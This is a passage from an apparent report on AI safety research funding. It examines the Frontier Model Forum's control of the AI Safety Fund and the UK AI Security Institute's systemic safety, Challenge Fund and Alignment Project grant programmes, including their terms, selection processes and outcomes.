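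The Forum took over the fund itself. The AI Safety Fund presented the change as an advantage, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. The Forum has the US tax status of a trade association, 501(c)(6), and is funded by its members' fees. Its board has one representative from each of the six member companies, and most of these representatives work in policy or external affairs. Four of the six companies are donors to the fund.

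An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page said that Meridian administered the fund "independently". The current version says that the Forum manages it directly. The Forum still promises to support independent research, but "independent" there describes the grantees, not the people choosing them.

What happened to the other safeguards is less clear. The 2024 calls required applicants to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. Neither the Forum's current page nor its announcement of the eleven awards mentions that policy or the advisory committee. The announcement refers only to "a rigorous review process". Both safeguards may still exist, and reviewers recruited by Meridian may have chosen most of the winners before the handover. But the Forum doesn't appear to have said who made the final decisions or whether its board approves grants. It could clarify much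 of this by publishing the policy and a list of reviewers.

### How much the industry's role matters

The promise to critics deals with only part of the problem, because a funder that never rejects a critic can still steer research through its choice of questions. The AISF's calls were mainly about what criminals can do with models, how to build safeguards against that, and how to oversee AI agents. These are serious subjects, and governments and EA funders also pay for work on them. But the calls didn't cover whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, how they handle incidents, or whether they release models too early.

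Researchers who want to study the companies' conduct probably have to find funding elsewhere. For example, Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A fund whose board includes OpenAI seems unlikely to pay for such an investigation.

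There is a decent case for taking the money anyway. Companies that profit from AI arguably ought to pay for checking it, and they can act on what evaluators find. Evaluators with ties to the industry also sometimes produce unflattering results. Nemesys, which has had two AISF grants, also tested a model for Amazon, a member of the Forum. It found that the model directly answered 44 questions that experts thought it should definitely have refused, and Amazon published the result in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). One example doesn't show that every such result is published, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that industry money buys good reviews.

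It is also difficult to avoid the AI industry's money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI, and Stan describes the next wave of safety philanthropy as dependent on AI companies going public. A crash in AI shares could hurt EA funders and the AISF at the same time, so the fund is a poor hedge against that risk. Still, Moskovitz may lose money if an evaluation embarrasses an AI developer, but unlike the developer, he doesn't have to defend the product to regulators.

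The Forum's control of the fund is probably a tolerable drawback for a technical team measuring what released models can do, provided that the grant agreement lets the team publish unwelcome results. It is a more serious drawback for a group that audits AI companies or advises governments on regulating them, because the group can no longer say that an outside administrator separates the companies from its grant.

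### The remaining money

The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. If the fund had $12 million, at most $2.8 million is left before running costs. The remainder may be smaller, because the executive director's letter in the Forum's annual report says more than $10 million has already been allocated. It would cover at most about six grants of the second round's average size. The Forum had revenue of only $3 million in its 2025 financial year, so it could not easily refill the fund without new contributions from its members or other donors.

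AI companies also pay for outside safety research in other ways. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. A doctoral student who could not spend $350,000 in a year might find those credits more useful than an AISF grant.

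The Forum plans to use the rest of the AISF for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. This suggests that it will choose the problems first and then look for people to work on them. It has already done this outside the fund, when it joined Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, to pay for a large study of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The form for researchers to register for future AISF rounds is no longer on the fund's page, and the Forum's *Publications* page listed no new AISF awards or calls between December 2025 and September 2026.

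## The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants

The British government funded the Systemic AI Safety Grants to study what happens when hospitals, courts, banks and employers come to rely on AI, a subject that Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund mostly do not fund. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, ran the programme. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, after applications had closed but before it announced the winners.

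### Systemic safety and model safety

Much AI safety research tries to make models safer, for example by testing them for dangerous capabilities. Systemic AI safety tries to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use the models. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the difference with AI-generated misinformation. Fine-tuning a model to make fewer false statements is model safety, which the grant call excluded. Helping people to trust genuine content, even if AI output is often unreliable, is systemic safety. The institute divided work on hacking the same way. Model evaluators measure how much a model helps an attacker, while systemic researchers study how vulnerable critical infrastructure is and how to protect it.

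One of AISI's example projects would map where people rely on AI too much or too little. If many infrastructure companies rely on AI, they may act on wrong outputs or have no plan if the system becomes unavailable. AISI wanted to know how much reliance is acceptable for a given task and what a good backup looks like. Another example concerned insurers, who would need better ways to price both the ongoing harms AI does to particular communities and rare catastrophes. Accurate prices would give companies a financial reason to deploy AI carefully.

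AISI wanted work on risks likely to appear within two to five years and was less interested in very advanced capabilities that might take much longer. It also hoped to fund groups it had "little awareness of or so far underestimated".

### The money and the timetable

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* names two leaders: Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI, and Shahar Avin, who was joining on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The programme's money was independent of EA funders, but Avin already knew their field well.

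AISI first called these "fast grants" and said it would invite proposals shortly. It opened applications almost five months later, on 15 October, after an election changed the government. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million and would support about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. The remaining £4.5 million would follow "in due course". Applicants had until 26 November to propose a 12-month project.

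AISI described the first grants as exploratory. It planned to use their results to choose directions for larger grants in a second phase, so it seemed that a small award could lead to a larger one.

### Who could apply, and on what terms

In May, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) asked only that researchers be "associated with" a host organisation. By the autumn, its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* required the project lead to be employed by an eligible organisation in the UK, which could be a university, business, civil society organisation or part of government. The employment requirement excluded the unaffiliated researchers whom the Long-Term Future Fund used to support, and a fiscal sponsor that only received the money would probably not have qualified as a host.

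Researchers abroad could be co-leads on a project with a British lead, but international partners could receive at most 30% of the grant (£60,000 for the largest award). The British host received all the money, passed on the foreign share and checked that the foreign partner was eligible. If the British lead left, the foreign co-lead couldn't take over.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, administered the grants under its standard terms. It usually pays universities 80% of a project's "full economic cost", which includes a share of buildings and administration. AISI's rules set the same rate for subcontractors and refer universities to UKRI's guidance for their own costs. At that rate, a university receiving £200,000 would have had to find another £50,000. British universities routinely accept these terms, though, so an applicant was less likely to be delayed by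 a dispute over overheads than with a funder that caps them at 10%.

Grantees owned their intellectual property but had to make every reasonable effort to share their results with the public. They also had to release any software under an open-source licence, unless UKRI agreed otherwise in writing.

The reporting requirements were heavy for a one-year grant, and the terms were much stricter than those of Schmidt Sciences' gifts. Grantees had to send AISI quarterly updates on progress and spending, take part in regular meetings and workshops, and submit a final report. They had to notify their project officer in writing if spending differed from the plan by more than 5% of the year's funding (£10,000 on the largest grant). The host had to cover any overrun. AISI allowed no extensions outside exceptional circumstances under equality law, so a team that lost its postdoc halfway through couldn't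 just finish a few months late.

### How AISI chose the winners

Two parts of UKRI ran the peer review: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which funds business innovation. Applicants needed only a rough budget at first. Those who passed the first sift were due to hear in mid-December and had until 9 January to supply a detailed budget.

The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers reduced them to a shortlist of 82. Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, chaired an expert panel that assessed the shortlist, and the institute chose the final 20.

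At most one in 15 applicants succeeded, compared with about one in nine for the AI Safety Fund. The £4 million budget comes to no more than about £13,000 per application, a poor return on several weeks' work. Of the applicants who reached the panel, about one in four succeeded.

AISI had promised to base its choice on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives, which left it free to pass over a highly ranked proposal. It doesn't seem to have published the rankings, so outsiders can't tell whether it did. Its process was still more transparent than the AI Safety Fund's, because AISI named the chair, gave the numbers at each stage and said who made the final decision.

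AISI had also warned applicants that it might use partial randomisation at the sift. Funders that do this typically let reviewers pick out the clearly strong and clearly weak proposals, then draw lots among the rest, because reviewers can't reliably rank middling proposals. That would have been reasonable for a call that covered both law and telecoms. It is unclear whether AISI used a lottery. In its account, AISI credits the shortlist to the reviewers and doesn't mention one. This is weak evidence that there wasn't one, since a short summary could easily leave it out.

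### The 20 projects

AISI published titles, leaders and a summary of themes, but not the size of each grant. The grouping below is based on the titles and that summary.

| Subject | Projects | Lead organisations |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 4 | Oxford, Edinburgh, Leeds, King's College London |
| Workplaces | 3 | Queen Mary, King's College London, Cambridge |
| Misinformation | 2 | Alan Turing Institute, Oxford |
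| Privacy | 2 | Glasgow, Southampton |
| Health | 1 | Newton's Tree |
| Law | 1 | Ulster |
| Finance | 1 | Edinburgh |
| Transport | 1 | Coventry |
| High-hazard industry | 1 | Health and Safety Executive |
| Learning from AI incidents | 1 | Nottingham |
| Confidential computing | 1 | Imperial College London |
| AI decision theory | 1 | Oxford |
| Unclear from the title | 1 | East Anglia |

The workplace projects cover AI risk training for union members, the effect of automation on operators' skills, and the use of AI in local government decisions. The health project covers oversight of language models in clinics, and the law project examines AI agents in judicial decision-making. One misinformation project is developing tools to help people judge whether content is reliable. The other, at the Turing Institute, studies how synthetic content can worsen unrest during a crisis.

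Some of the funded projects were on the border between systemic and model safety. AISI described the decision theory work as a fundamental improvement that would help AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices", which sounds much like model safety. As with Schmidt Sciences' first cohort, the published scope was not a reliable guide to what the funder would accept.

Universities led 17 of the 20 projects, though the programme may have been open to entrepreneurs and charities. The exceptions were the Turing Institute, the company Newton's Tree and the Health and Safety Executive, a government regulator. Of the three programmes, this one probably did the most to bring in new people. None of the eleven organisations that won AI Safety Fund grants in 2025 appears on AISI's list. The recipients included specialists in maritime robotics and trade unions, who do not usually receive AI safety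 grants, although some of the academics may have had EA money before.

### What one grant produced

When Donelan announced the programme, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was due to help deliver it. The October announcement no longer listed the institute as a partner, but the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) later won one of the grants.

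CETaS released early findings in November 2025. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board*, described how both sides used AI-generated content during the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran. Iran's supreme leader posted a synthetic image of missile strikes that received over 6 million views. Israel's foreign minister shared an AI-generated video that made the bombing of Evin prison look precise, when the real attack had killed civilians. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, identified several fake videos as authentic.

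The full report followed in February 2026. The researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI had helped create or spread false information.

One case followed the murders in Southport, in north-west England, that July. The website Channel3Now first published a false name for the suspect. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that CETaS traced the site to a service that marketed AI-generated content to people seeking "passive income". The researchers concluded that the motive was mainly money, and asked the communications regulator Ofcom to look at how advertising rewards such sites. They also wanted chatbots to warn users that answers about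 an unfolding incident are unreliable, and the government to prepare a crisis plan that set thresholds for intervening.

Fifteen cases show that AI is regularly involved, but not that there would have been less disorder without it. Someone could have typed the false name into an ordinary website. The advertising recommendation is convincing partly because cutting off the revenue would help whether a person or a model wrote the story. It is also a good example of systemic safety because it doesn't require changing a model.

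### The second phase

The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't appear to have opened the promised second phase. In mid-2025, its *Grants* page listed the systemic programme as closed and didn't mention another round. AISI also doesn't seem to have explained what happened to the remaining £4.5 million.

Some of it may have gone into the Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme that AISI launched on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after changing its name. The sums are similar, but the government didn't connect them when it announced the fund. The timing suggests that plans changed early, because the first phase was supposed to guide later grants and its projects could hardly have produced results by March.

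*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the institute's change from "safety" to "security" removed civil society's concerns from its scope. The 20 awards are evidence against a strong version of this claim, because AISI announced training for union members and research on wearable devices under its new name. But researchers had designed those projects before the change, and the later programmes fit the criticism better. The paper also notes that ministers created AISI without legislation and that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. Researchers who turn to government funding because donors can change their minds therefore face a similar risk from ministers.

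### The Challenge Fund

The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described the fund as part of the institute's "renewed security focus". The fund's priorities included preventing the misuse of AI, protecting critical systems and keeping autonomous systems under human oversight. A project on AI failures in energy grids could have suited either this fund or the systemic programme, but training for union members would have been much harder to justify under the Challenge Fund.

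The maximum grant was again £200,000, with a minimum of £50,000, but universities and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply without a British lead. The process was also quicker. AISI aimed to answer an expression of interest within two to four weeks, spend about two weeks improving the full proposal with the applicant, and decide within another four. This would take eight to ten weeks, compared with about four months at Open Philanthropy.

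The payment terms were worse, because AISI originally planned to pay only when a project had finished, which few small organisations could afford. The AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* explains that it switched to monthly payments in arrears after complaints. A small non-profit still had to pay the first salaries from its own reserves unless AISI made an exception. The fund drew over a hundred applications in its first three months and closed on 1 August 2025, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025).

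### The Alignment Project

AISI's next programme, the Alignment Project, moved further from systemic safety, since much alignment research is the model-focused work that the systemic call had excluded. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of funders and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* reports that universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide could apply. Recipients could also get computing power and advice from AISI's researchers, and start-ups could seek venture capital from the private backers.

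By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* and AISI's own pages list these backers:

- **Public bodies and research organisations:** the British, Canadian and Australian AI institutes, UKRI, the British research agency ARIA, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.
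- **Companies:** OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.
- **Philanthropic and investment funders:** Schmidt Sciences, AISTOF, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving is not among them, so this is a large source of alignment money that Good Ventures doesn't directly control. It does depend on AI companies, though, and OpenAI's £5.6 million alone is about a fifth of the total. Grantees still have more distance from industry than they would with the AI Safety Fund, because the programme is run by a government institute rather than the companies' own trade body.

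The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects in eight countries. At most 7.5% of applications were funded, about the same rate as for the systemic grants. But AISI rejected most applicants before they had written a full proposal, and it funded about three in five of those who wrote one. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the largest systemic grant.

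One award went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, for an AI system designed to be safe partly by having one component check another's hypotheses. Another went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying incentives and rules for deployed AI systems. Their work is close to systemic safety, so the subject hasn't disappeared entirely, but a hospital or a trade union would struggle to present its concerns as alignment research.

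Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, as does Buck Shlegeris, who runs the Coefficient-funded Redwood Research. The advisers guide the project's direction, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. Bengio may therefore have had no part in LawZero's award. AISI doesn't explain in its announcement how it handled the conflict of interest.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both said that a second round would open that summer. By August AISI had updated the website of *The Alignment Project* to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to run other academic grant programmes, but gave no dates. Two promised rounds have now failed to open on schedule, so applicants would be wise not to budget for a British grant until the application form is open.
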